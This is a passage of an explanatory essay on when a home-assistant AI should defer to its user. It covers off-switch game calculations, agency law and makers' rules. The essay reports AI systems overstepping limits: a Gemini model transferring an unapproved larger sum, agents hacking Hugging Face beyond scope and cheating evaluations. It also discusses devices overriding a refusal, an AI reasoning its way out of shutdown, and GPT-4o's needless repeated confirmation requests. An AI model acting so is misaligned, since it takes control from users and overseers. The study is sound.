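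It also matters which mistakes Ruth makes. Wängberg and colleagues let the person's error rate differ between good and bad proposals. Suppose, in Ruth's case, that the device is 95% confident and she approves everything. Waiting is then worth 8.5, the same as acting, so asking her neither helps nor harms. If she instead blocks every bad proposal but also refuses 11% of the good ones, waiting is worth less than acting. The awkward result is that a confident device has more reason to bypass a careful person who sometimes refuses good proposals than someone who approves everything.

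Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an act worth $U$ is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person is. As $\beta$ approaches 0 she becomes always right, and as it grows her verdict approaches a coin toss. If $\beta$ is 5, Ruth refuses a change she wants 12% of the time and allows one she doesn't want only 2% of the time. At 95% confidence, waiting is then worth about 8.35, so even this kinder assumption leaves the device better off acting.

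If the device's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an act as it gets better for her, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the device's best guess. The first term is large when the device is unsure and she responds to what is good for her. The second is large when the device expects that the choice matters a lot and that she will overrule its guess.

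The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The researchers add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Ruth is a harder case than either. An error rate is a crude measure of impaired judgement, because the impairment can vary from one decision to the next.

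Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that a device did the most good when its uncertainty about what the person wanted matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait for the person but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss was steeper when it had more options. A maker who tries to keep a device deferential by making it less certain may therefore make it less useful.

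The device can mishear a person even if that person never makes a mistake. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, suppose a bad line reverses one answer in fifty. Asking Alice is then worth about 39.7, less than booking at once. As Neth argues, the device is guaranteed to defer only if it has both a reason to learn what the person wants and a reliable way to find out.

### Devices that don't keep track of their uncertainty

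A device has a reason to wait only if it represents its own doubt. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examined how this works when a device has to learn a person's tastes from examples. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message before the other acts. Here the message is a list of the person's choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she prefers. The device estimates her tastes from the list, then decides whether to make a new recipe, stick with the old one, or leave the choice to her.

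They proved that if the person sometimes chooses wrongly and the device has no uncertainty about her tastes, deferring is never its best option. If she sometimes errs and the device is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on the numbers, as it did for Ruth. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the device saw 30 noisy preferences. A device that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Devices that kept a range of possible tastes made broadly similar decisions, even though they calculated the range differently. So for a maker, having the device represent its uncertainty at all seems to matter more than having it do so perfectly.

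Benavoli and colleagues also considered people who can't tell two options apart. Ruth might feel this way about two free mornings. If the device is certain of her tastes and knows the options are too close for her to distinguish, it has no reason to defer. If it is uncertain of her tastes, her indecision turns the value of asking into two numbers, one for each option, with a small deduction for the indecision. Whether the device asks may then depend on whether it uses the lower number or the higher one, and Ruth's state of mind doesn't settle which it should use.

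When sending messages has a downside, a device that is certain of the person's tastes never defers, even to someone who judges perfectly. An uncertain device weighs the benefit of deferring against that downside, as it would with any other question.

Neth questions whether a device must value answers at all. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably avoid information, because the information might mislead it. Exact revision by Bayes' rule is also too hard to compute in general, so real devices will only approximate it. An agent that knows it may revise its beliefs wrongly is sometimes better off refusing free information. A maker could avoid the first problem by not building devices that give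 the worst case extra weight, but many people are cautious in that way and might want a device that is too. These arguments show that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often a home assistant would fail to defer.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

So far we have assumed that Ruth knows everything relevant to her own good. In practice, she knows how she feels about the visit, but only the device has read the clinic's booking page. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

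In their first example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The device has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the device knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running compatible code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running version 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly and is worth −1, but running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and is worth −5.

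If the device always asks, the woman can't tell which code it has. Her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the device instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she knows the code is new whenever it asks, and the average rises to 1.75. This is the best arrangement, so the device should act without asking her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and it shares her goal.

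One would expect the device to defer more if she knew more. A second example shows that it can defer less. There are now three equally likely versions of the system, and two equally likely types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the device always to ask, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, but the right verdict on those two depends on the code. It is then better for the device to run code A without asking and to ask about code B, so that she can infer from a question that the code is B. This raises the average to 1.33.

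Garber and colleagues show that giving the device less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send the person more messages. In one of their games, adding a single possible message takes the device from always asking to almost never asking. Some of these effects remain even if the person infers nothing from being asked. The researchers built these games to prove that such cases exist, so the games don't show how common they are. But if the person already knows everything the device knows, or the device can tell her all of it, always asking is among the best arrangements. For Ruth, that favours a message containing the relevant facts over a bare "Shall I rebook?", though the model leaves out the effort of reading it.

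In optimal play, better information never makes the shared outcome worse. When the woman learns her full version number, she loses some of her say and gets better results. If only results matter, she has no reason to object.

### Obeying an order and inferring a wish

In the off-switch game, the device decides whether to ask and then accepts the person's answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a device that hears an order and then decides whether to follow it. Each action has features, and the person gives each feature a weight that the device doesn't know. The device estimates the weights from every order so far and takes the action that looks best on that estimate.

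On average, a device that makes the best possible use of a person's orders does at least as well as one that obeys them all. Such a device obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when the order is the best one, so the share of orders it obeys settles at the share the person gets right. A more erratic person gains more from the device in the long run, although it takes longer to learn her weights. In the end Ruth's orders would not change what the device did, because it would follow only those that matched what it would have chosen anyway.

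These results assume that the device has the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues warn that it almost certainly won't. Suppose the device assumes that Ruth cares only about short waits and short journeys. She tells it to book a later appointment at a clinic across town, because a nurse there looked after her husband. No combination of weights on those two features makes that the best choice, so the device treats the order as a mistake and disobeys her because its model leaves out something that matters to her.

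Milli and colleagues found that a device with missing features obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that simply obeys. A device with extra, irrelevant features obeys more and still does better than one that simply obeys. They recommend that makers err on the side of obedience for now. They also found that a device that estimates the weights in one simple way will follow nearly any first order, so if it is about to disobey that order, it probably has the wrong model. In Ruth's case, the device should then assume that it has missed something and book the clinic she asked for.

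### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the person's verdict is the only source of information about what she wants. If the device had other sources, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide for itself. The problem of fully updated deference develops this objection, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

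The argument starts with a device that considers several goals people might have and believes that the people know which is right. If it had to commit to one goal now, it would do better to let the people take over. But it could also keep running, watch people until it has worked out the right goal, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. Some doubt may remain that no observation could remove, but the device can only average over the remaining possibilities, which amounts to having a fixed goal. So once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off.

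The 2022 essay illustrates the worry with an AI built to serve human preferences that announces a plan to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, when it should be unsure whether humans want the paperclips at all. Similarly, a home assistant might be certain that Ruth wants to attend the memory clinic and unsure only which morning suits her. It would ask her about the morning every time, but never whether she wanted to go.

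Defenders of assistance games reply that this objection confuses two problems. If the device starts by giving the person's true goal some probability and learns correctly, it will be right by the time it stops deferring, and overruling her will serve her better than obeying. The danger arises when the device's starting assumptions rule out her true goal, which can happen with any method of learning what people want.

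The critics can accept this and still object, because people need an off switch precisely for cases where the device starts from bad assumptions. A maker who could guarantee that the device's hypotheses included the truth would hardly need the switch. The device can't be counted on to notice the fault either, because it uses those same assumptions to judge what counts as a mistake.

A more practical reply is that learning never finishes. Ruth's wishes change and new situations come up, so there will always be some doubt that more evidence could reduce. This is plausible for a home assistant, but the device can stop asking before it knows everything about her. In the rebooking example, a device that expects Ruth to be wrong one time in ten stops asking at 94.7% confidence, and an overconfident device could reach that level in a few weeks.

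Some defenders go further and argue that critics are asking for the impossible, because any rational learner that let people correct it forever would at some point conclude that those people were confused. If that is right, lasting deference has to come from something other than uncertainty.

### Evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to describe what is missing by distinguishing three roles that annotators' judgements can have. Annotators compare a language model's answers and say which is better, and developers often train models on these judgements.

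Under "extension", the annotators apply the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time for, and the developers can overrule them freely. Under "evidence", the annotators know something the developers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. Under "authority", the annotators' judgement binds the developers to some degree because of who the annotators are, even if the developers think it is wrong. Authority gives someone a reason to act directly, while evidence gives them a reason to believe something, and a reason to act may follow from that belief.

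When the device answers a routine message for Ruth, it is extending her judgement, and she can overrule it without justifying herself. In the off-switch game, the device treats her answers as evidence, so its reason to defer to her ends once it knows better than she does. But if she has authority over her calendar, her refusal still counts even when the device is sure she is mistaken.

Her error rate also means something different in each case. It makes sense to stop consulting a source that is often wrong, but Coyne points out that it makes little sense to treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with the developers. A device that stops asking Ruth because she rejects too many of its proposals does much the same to her. Unless the device can check her verdicts independently, it will also tend to estimate how often she is wrong from how often she disagrees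 with it, which is circular.

A verdict can both be evidence and have authority. Coyne gives the example of juries, whose verdicts people may have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. If Ruth refuses the earlier slot, the device can leave the appointment alone and also lower its estimate that she wants such changes. It can tell her why it thinks she would be better off going sooner. But if she has authority here, it can't rebook just because her "no" failed to convince it.

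The off-switch calculation does not include that restriction. Suppose the device was 95% confident that Ruth wanted the change, she is wrong one time in ten, and she has just said no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the change is still about 68%. Rebooking despite her refusal is worth 0.36 on average, slightly more than leaving the visit where it is.

One response is to treat disobedience as bad in itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would not be indifferent between obeying and evading a request to shut down, even if everything that followed were identical, because evading it means going against what someone told it to do. If defying Ruth carries a penalty of more than 0.36, the device leaves the appointment alone. But if it had been 99% confident before she spoke, rebooking would be worth 7.5,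 and the penalty would have to be more than twenty times as large to prevent it. A fixed penalty therefore gives her refusal more weight, but a sufficiently confident device could still override it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two matters more firmly. The person's message includes an instruction about shutting down as well as her preferences about the task, and neither should depend on the other. In a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one thing can make up for a loss of another. If complying with a refusal ranked above convenience in this way, the device would not be justified in rebooking, however confident it was about the earlier slot. But it would also have to comply when it had misheard Ruth, unless it could check with her first.

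A maker could also train a device to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an AI choose between acting and asking, and includes the off-switch game as a special case. But the AI in that paper asks because of the rewards it has learned, rather than because it doubts what the person wants. A device trained this way might ask even when it was 99% sure what the person wanted. It is less clear how reliably it would ask in a new situation, since the paper describes this kind of deference as a learned policy that depends on context.

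### Could the device have authority over Ruth?

Something has to justify authority, and Coyne mentions consent, fairness, democratic representation and usefulness in achieving people's ends. Usefulness creates a difficulty, because a very useful device might then have authority over the person it acts for. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of authority based on usefulness in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that authority normally has to serve the people under it. On his account, one party has authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by treating the party's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons alone. The directive should reflect those reasons, and it replaces the person's own weighing of them.

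On this test, the device might have some authority over Ruth. Suppose it checks each new medicine against her prescriptions and is far more reliable at this than she is. If it tells her not to take two pills together, she will probably do better to treat that as settled than to work it out herself. Raz's account allows authority to be this narrow, so the device could have authority over drug interactions without having any over what she eats for lunch.

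The case for letting the device decide is much weaker for the clinic visit. Raz adds that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. Ruth gains nothing worthwhile by working out for herself whether two drugs interact, but she has reason to decide how she spends her week and how much she wants to know about her memory, even if she decides badly. The device's directive must also rest on reasons that apply to Ruth. A device fails this condition if its maker has it discourage cancellations to protect the maker from lawsuits, even if the advice happens to be good.

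Passing the test would not entitle the device to act for Ruth against her will, either. It would show that she ought to follow a directive, not that the device may carry it out after she refuses. She may be foolish to refuse an operation her doctor recommends, but the doctor still can't operate without her consent.

The same test gives only weak support to Ruth's authority over the device. If the device knows better than she does, it would more reliably do what is good for her by ignoring her orders. If her authority rested only on getting better results, it would therefore end at the same point as the device's deference based on evidence. Her claim has to rest on the importance of running her own life, which doesn't depend on how well the device can predict her, or on the terms on which she let the device into her life. Those terms are a weaker basis, since Anna set up the device and its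 maker wrote most of them.

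## What has the device been authorised to do when its instructions are unclear?

Long before there were devices, the law of agency developed rules about what someone may do when given unclear instructions. In this law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. Suppose that Ruth employs a human assistant, Tom, who keeps her diary. On Tuesday she tells him to cancel Thursday.

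### What a human assistant could do

Tom has actual authority to do something if, when he does it, he reasonably believes Ruth wants him to, based on what she has conveyed to him. He can have this authority even if she privately meant something else. For example, if she has complained about the lunch all morning and Tom cancels it, he probably acted with authority even if she meant the clinic.

Open Casebook's *Agency*, part of a free law textbook, reproduces the rule for interpreting instructions. If Tom is acting for Ruth and knows what she means by a phrase, he should follow that meaning. For example, she might call the clinic "Thursday" because she always goes on a Thursday. If he doesn't know what she means, he should interpret her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances and his duty of loyalty to her.

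The rule doesn't specify a probability, but a reasonable person who owed Ruth loyalty would presumably want to be surer before giving up a clinic slot than before cancelling a lunch. The calculation about questions supports the same conclusion. If the two readings are equally plausible, Tom can't reasonably believe she wants either appointment cancelled, so he has to ask. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that agents sometimes have a duty to seek clarification.

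Authority to do a task includes authority to do whatever the task requires. In Open Casebook's example, a driver taking a package across the country may buy petrol on the sender's behalf but not a games console. If Ruth tells Tom to cancel the lunch, he may ring her friend to do so. It is less clear that he may book a new clinic appointment, because he can cancel one without booking another.

Tom has a duty to stay within his authority and to follow lawful instructions from Ruth and anyone she has designated. If Ruth's daughter Anna rings and tells him to keep the clinic visit, her instruction binds him only if Ruth has designated her or if the two women appointed him together as "coprincipals".

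The law also protects the clinic, which doesn't know what Ruth told Tom, through apparent authority. This depends on what the third party reasonably believes (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025), whereas actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. If Ruth once told the receptionist that Tom handles her bookings and he cancels the wrong appointment, the clinic can treat the cancellation as hers and give the slot away. The receptionist's belief must come from something Ruth said or did, so Anna giving the clinic Tom's number wouldn't be enough. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Ruth dismisses Tom and tells nobody, the clinic can keep accepting his cancellations until it has reason to doubt them.

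Ruth can also approve a cancellation afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a textbook chapter, ratification usually has the same effect as if the principal had given authority at the start, and in some circumstances silence counts as approval. Ratification, like acting first and letting Ruth object, depends on her finding out what happened.

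An agent has more freedom in an emergency. If something unforeseen happens and the agent can't practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. The textbook's example is a 1943 case about Mumm champagne. The American importer had no authority to sue a rival whose bottles had a red stripe that infringed the French producer's trademark, but the court allowed the lawsuit because the importer couldn't ask for permission while France was under German occupation. A Montana law, *When agent may disobey instructions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2013), even lets an agent disobey if this is clearly in the principal's interest and there isn't time to consult the principal. *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* adds that the agent must act in good faith, and that the law has been slow to apply the idea to new kinds of case.

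Suppose the clinic writes on Wednesday that it will drop any patient who hasn't confirmed by six o'clock, and Ruth is on a train with her phone off. If she hadn't asked to cancel that visit, Tom could probably confirm it. A device in Ruth's kitchen would need this exception less often, because it can usually speak to her. The exception also wouldn't let a device move her visit after she had refused, because she was there and had answered, even though the off-switch calculation gave a confident device a reason to move it.

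### Who is responsible for the device

Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software can't legally be an agent. The Restatement's commentary says that "at present" computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and some scholars think the case for applying agency law grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. For now, a device can't agree to act for Ruth, which the definition of agency requires. It owes her no duties, and she can't sue it.

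If Tom spends more than Ruth allowed, he may have to make up the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent who overspends by $50 and owes that amount. When a device overspends, one of the people or companies involved bears the loss, and the law has only partly settled which one.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An order for medicine that the device places can therefore be binding. The Act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. This might help Ruth if she entered the wrong quantity on a pharmacy's automated site, but it is less clear that it would help if her own device misunderstood her.

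In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It was obvious which company ran that chatbot. Ruth uses her device, but Anna configured it and the maker built it, so a tribunal would have more parties to consider when deciding who was responsible.

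*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies agency law to an AI agent that a government department has told to handle complaints and refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If the agent grants a refund below that limit on a false premise, it has still acted within its authority, and the citizen can rely on the refund. So whoever sets a limit accepts the risk of mistakes within it. If Anna sets a weekly limit on what the device can spend at the pharmacy, and it places a duplicate order below that limit, she or Ruth will probably have to deal with it.

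The same work describes the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. The directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, so an injured person need not prove fault. This includes defects that arise because the system kept learning after it was deployed. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Product liability mainly covers injury and damage, so it would do little for a friend left alone in a restaurant.

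Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents, without claiming that it applies to them directly. He doubts that the usual remedies would work. Rewarding a device might not change how it pursues a goal, people may be unable to monitor it because it works so fast, and it is unclear what a fine would achieve. He recommends making the development and use of such systems more visible, dividing liability among those who design, operate and use them, and making agents loyal to wider social interests as well as to their users. This wider loyalty would give Ruth's friend some claim to consideration, which ordinary agency law doesn't.

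Loyalty is the hardest part of the law to apply to AI agents, because human agents are disloyal mainly out of self-interest and there is only limited evidence of self-interest in AI agents. But Kolt points out that an AI agent can still fail its user, for example by using confidential information to create personalized marketing. A company would presumably benefit from that, which supports Lange's proposal to place a trustee's duties on makers.

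Those duties would be demanding if they followed the rules for human agents. Under the American Law Institute's text, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only to a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. If makers had to meet that standard, a box that Anna ticked during set-up would hardly excuse a maker whose device steered Ruth towards the maker's own pharmacy.

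*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a developer has taken reasonable care if the system's design enforces the habits of people who plan together, such as confirming a commitment before making it. The standard doesn't require anyone to decide what the device owes. A court could check whether the confirmation step existed, which is easier than judging whether a model's output was reasonable. The paper also argues that a single permission prompt at set-up does little for an agent that acts for months, and Ruth's device is such an agent. The weakness is that a developer might meet the standard with prompts that people approve without reading.

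Other scholars want AI systems to have legal duties of their own. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal actions even when their principals ordered them. They would have these duties as "legal actors", without being legal persons. These duties wouldn't help with "cancel Thursday", since the device can lawfully cancel either appointment. According to the review, the scholarship also relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other legal systems, so a maker that sells the same assistant in many countries can't assume these rules apply everywhere.

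### The rules makers write

In practice, what a device does when its instructions are unclear depends more on its maker's written rules than on agency law. Two of the most detailed sets of rules come from companies whose models other businesses build into their products.

The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Some of OpenAI's rules come first, and nobody else can change them. Next come instructions that OpenAI sets at the system level, then those of the developer (the business that builds a product on the model), then those of the user. At the bottom are guidelines, which are defaults that developers and users can override. Text that the model comes across, such as an email or a web page, has no authority of its own. If a message from the clinic told the device to book a private scan, it would therefore be information for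 Ruth, not an order.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, "operators" (the businesses that deploy the model) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the ranking isn't strict. It should treat an operator rather like a fairly trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions even when the operator gives no reasons. By default, it should treat a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against them. For instance, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator prefers, so that they can look elsewhere.

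Neither document gives a caretaker a special role. If Anna and Ruth both talk to the device, both are presumably users. Anthropic's text allows different users to have authority over different things if the operator explains who has authority over what. A company that sells home assistants could therefore let Anna decide on medicine orders and Ruth on lunches. The company would be making that choice, and the women might not agree with it.

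The Model Spec and the constitution treat ambiguity similarly. The Model Spec has the model look for the user's underlying intention and ask when a request is materially unclear, weighing the risk of a wrong assumption against the burden of another question. The constitution warns against interpreting a request too literally or too liberally, and has Claude ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It also lists respect for a user's right to make decisions about their own life as a requirement of helpfulness.

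Both texts are stricter about acts that are hard to undo. The Model Spec has the model agree a "scope of autonomy" with the person, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must stop and ask. Within that scope it should prefer reversible steps. The constitution asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. It also asks Claude to avoid needless waiting on longer tasks, for example by making choices that people can easily reverse. On Thursday, both texts would probably let the device cancel the lunch if Ruth's meaning was fairly clear, but have it ask before giving up a clinic slot. Both describe how the makers want their models to behave, and training doesn't guarantee that the models will.

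The makers' documents leave much to defaults, which are also decisions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a way to tell whose decisions they are. It defines a mandate as a record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do, which the principal can revoke. A thermostat's temperature setting is a very small mandate, because the person who sets it gives the thermostat a task. A setting that only adjusts a service the system already provides is not a mandate, because the resulting behaviour comes from the designer's aims or the system's own inferences. So if Ruth tells the device always to check twice before it cancels a medical visit, she has given it a mandate to check. If it checks because the maker set that as the default, it is following the maker's wishes, even if Ruth would have chosen the same.

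Doing nothing can be a default too. Microsoft's design guidelines tell designers to resolve the ambiguity or "gracefully degrade" the service when a system is uncertain about a user's goals. For a calendar, that could mean leaving every appointment in place until Ruth answers, or cancelling whatever is easiest to rebook. If Ruth goes to bed without answering, the first rule keeps the lunch and the second probably cancels it. In both cases the maker, rather than Ruth, made the choice when it decided what the device should do if nobody replied.

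### Referring back and pausing

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that people usually specify the result they want much more clearly than who may decide what along the way. A user may be happy for an agent to gather information but still expect to make the important decisions themselves. Two proposals from 2026 try to build that expectation into the agent.

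Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that developers should train agents to leave agreements, commitments and priorities with the user. An agent could do a lot of work unsupervised within a mandate the user has approved, but it would refer any commitment beyond that mandate back to the user. He extends this to robots and other devices in homes. If the clinic's booking agent asked Ruth's device to sign her up for weekly video calls, the device would have to ask Ruth first. He worries that devices which accept such requests from one another could gradually come to serve purposes nobody authorised. He has the same worry about devices that follow instructions from people they haven't been assigned to follow, or that act on intentions they infer from someone's gaze or behaviour, for example by clearing Ruth's day because she sighed at her calendar.

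This works only if there is a mandate to check against. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a digitally signed statement that lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval from a person, whether the agent may delegate to others, and when the permission expires. Each later action carries a mark showing whether a person specifically approved it or it merely falls within the mandate. Ruth's mandate might let the device move lunches freely, require her approval for anything medical, and expire at the end of the year. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key agreed to these terms, but that person could be Anna rather than Ruth.

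Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose "informed abstention", in which an agent stops before an unjustified step, names what is missing and takes a definite action to get it. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

| Gap | What is missing | What the device could do on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A detail that the operation requires | Ask, "Do you mean the lunch or the clinic?" |
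| Verification | Confirmation of the current state, or that an earlier step worked | Check the clinic's website once more, and hand the matter to a person if it still shows no cancellation. |
| Authority | Explicit approval for a commitment or a serious change | Ask, "Shall I cancel the memory clinic at 10.30? The next free date is in March." |

The last question is more useful than "Are you sure?" because Ruth can see what she would be approving. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want those who deploy the agent to decide in advance which types of action are serious enough to need approval, because a model judging this for itself can make mistakes or be persuaded not to ask. This makes the device more predictable, but it also lets its maker make another decision about Ruth's week.

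### How well agents keep to their authority

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their proposal on seven models in 144 simulated situations involving staff records and computer servers. In 120 of them, something was missing and the agent should have paused. In the other 24, the user had supplied it and the agent should have gone ahead. Each model worked without a policy on pausing, then with a written policy in its instructions, and then with a check in the surrounding software. The software intercepted each action before it happened, and a separate model judged whether the user had approved it. The results for three of the models show how differently they behaved:

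| Model | Set-up | Paused when it should | Went ahead when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No policy | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| | Written policy | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| | Software check | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No policy | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| | Written policy | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| | Software check | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No policy | 50.8% | 91.7% |
| | Written policy | 63.3% | 83.3% |
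| | Software check | 87.5% | 75.0% |

With a written policy, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 tasks the user had already approved, because it kept asking for confirmation it had already received. A home assistant like that would ask Ruth whether she meant the lunch, hear "yes", and ask again. Other models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, improved on both measures with the same policy. The software check made every model safer, but it made Llama more obstructive. With only 24 approved tasks, each one changes a score by about four points, so the smaller differences mean little.

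The check is also limited to whether the user in the conversation has approved the action. It doesn't establish whether that person was entitled to approve it, which matters more in a home than in an office.

Authority can lapse between an instruction and the act. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), something the agents were working on changed owner without anyone telling them, so an earlier approval no longer covered the action. All five models mostly completed the tasks anyway, though they followed the rules better when they were notified of the change. A human agent would have some excuse, because under the American Law Institute's rules a withdrawal of authority takes effect only once the principal has notified the agent. But a device can check much more easily than Tom can, and the paper recommends that agents confirm their authority when they act. If Ruth says on Tuesday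 that the clinic visit can be cancelled but tells Anna on Wednesday that she'll attend after all, a device that asks again before cancelling would catch the change.

In other cases the agent has the relevant information and acts anyway. In one attempt at *Bank-World* (2026), a test built around simulated banking tasks, a Gemini model had approval to transfer $43,650. The model found evidence that the right amount was $51,800, asked for new approval, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the larger sum. The manager approved it about three minutes later, which might well have counted as ratification under agency law. The attempt scored zero, which seems right for judging whether an agent can be trusted, because the agent couldn't have predicted the manager's decision. In another attempt the same model waited for approval and got full marks.

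The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security evaluations. Sunehag, drawing on the investigators' reports, writes that the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely stopped them. Agents that began looking for ways to cheat the evaluation had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible. Although managing a calendar is very different from a hacking exercise, Ruth could easily ask for something impossible too, and a device needs an acceptable way to report that it can't be done.

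Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an evaluation of fourteen models over eighteen months by Rabanser and colleagues (2026). Accuracy improved substantially, but acting without authorization or beyond set limits remained among the most persistent problems. The maker of a home assistant therefore can't safely assume that a more capable model will follow Ruth's instructions more closely. The maker has good reason to put the check on cancelling a clinic visit in the software around the model, where the model can't skip it.

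## How can a helpful device leave people with less control?

A device can stay within its authority, do what its user wants, and still leave her with less say over her own life. Brey points out a paradox in home automation, which is supposed to give people control but requires them to give some of it up. He cites David Tennenhouse, then a vice president at Intel, who argued that people who leave minor tasks to computers are free to concentrate on important ones. This is often true, and Ruth loses little if she no longer decides when the boiler comes on. But minor tasks can add up to something important, and a device that follows her wishes can also change those wishes.

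People are disempowered when they lose influence over outcomes, even if the outcomes suit them. A satisfied user may have lost a great deal of influence, so asking whether she is happy won't always reveal the loss.

### Measuring influence

Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In symbols,

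$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

where $A$ is what the person does, $S'$ is the state afterwards and $H$ is uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain an observer is about the outcome, and the second is how uncertain the observer remains after learning what the person did.

Suppose Ruth's heating panel has four buttons, for 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees. If every button works and she is equally likely to press any of them, there are four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the device instead sets the heating to 20 degrees whatever she presses, her action makes no difference, so her empowerment is 0, even on days when she wanted 20 degrees.

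In an intermediate case, the device follows her half the time and otherwise sets 20 degrees. An observer's uncertainty about the outcome is then about 1.55 bits, and it falls to 0.75 bits once the observer knows which button she pressed. Her empowerment is the difference, 0.8 bits, so ignoring her half the time removes more than half of her influence.

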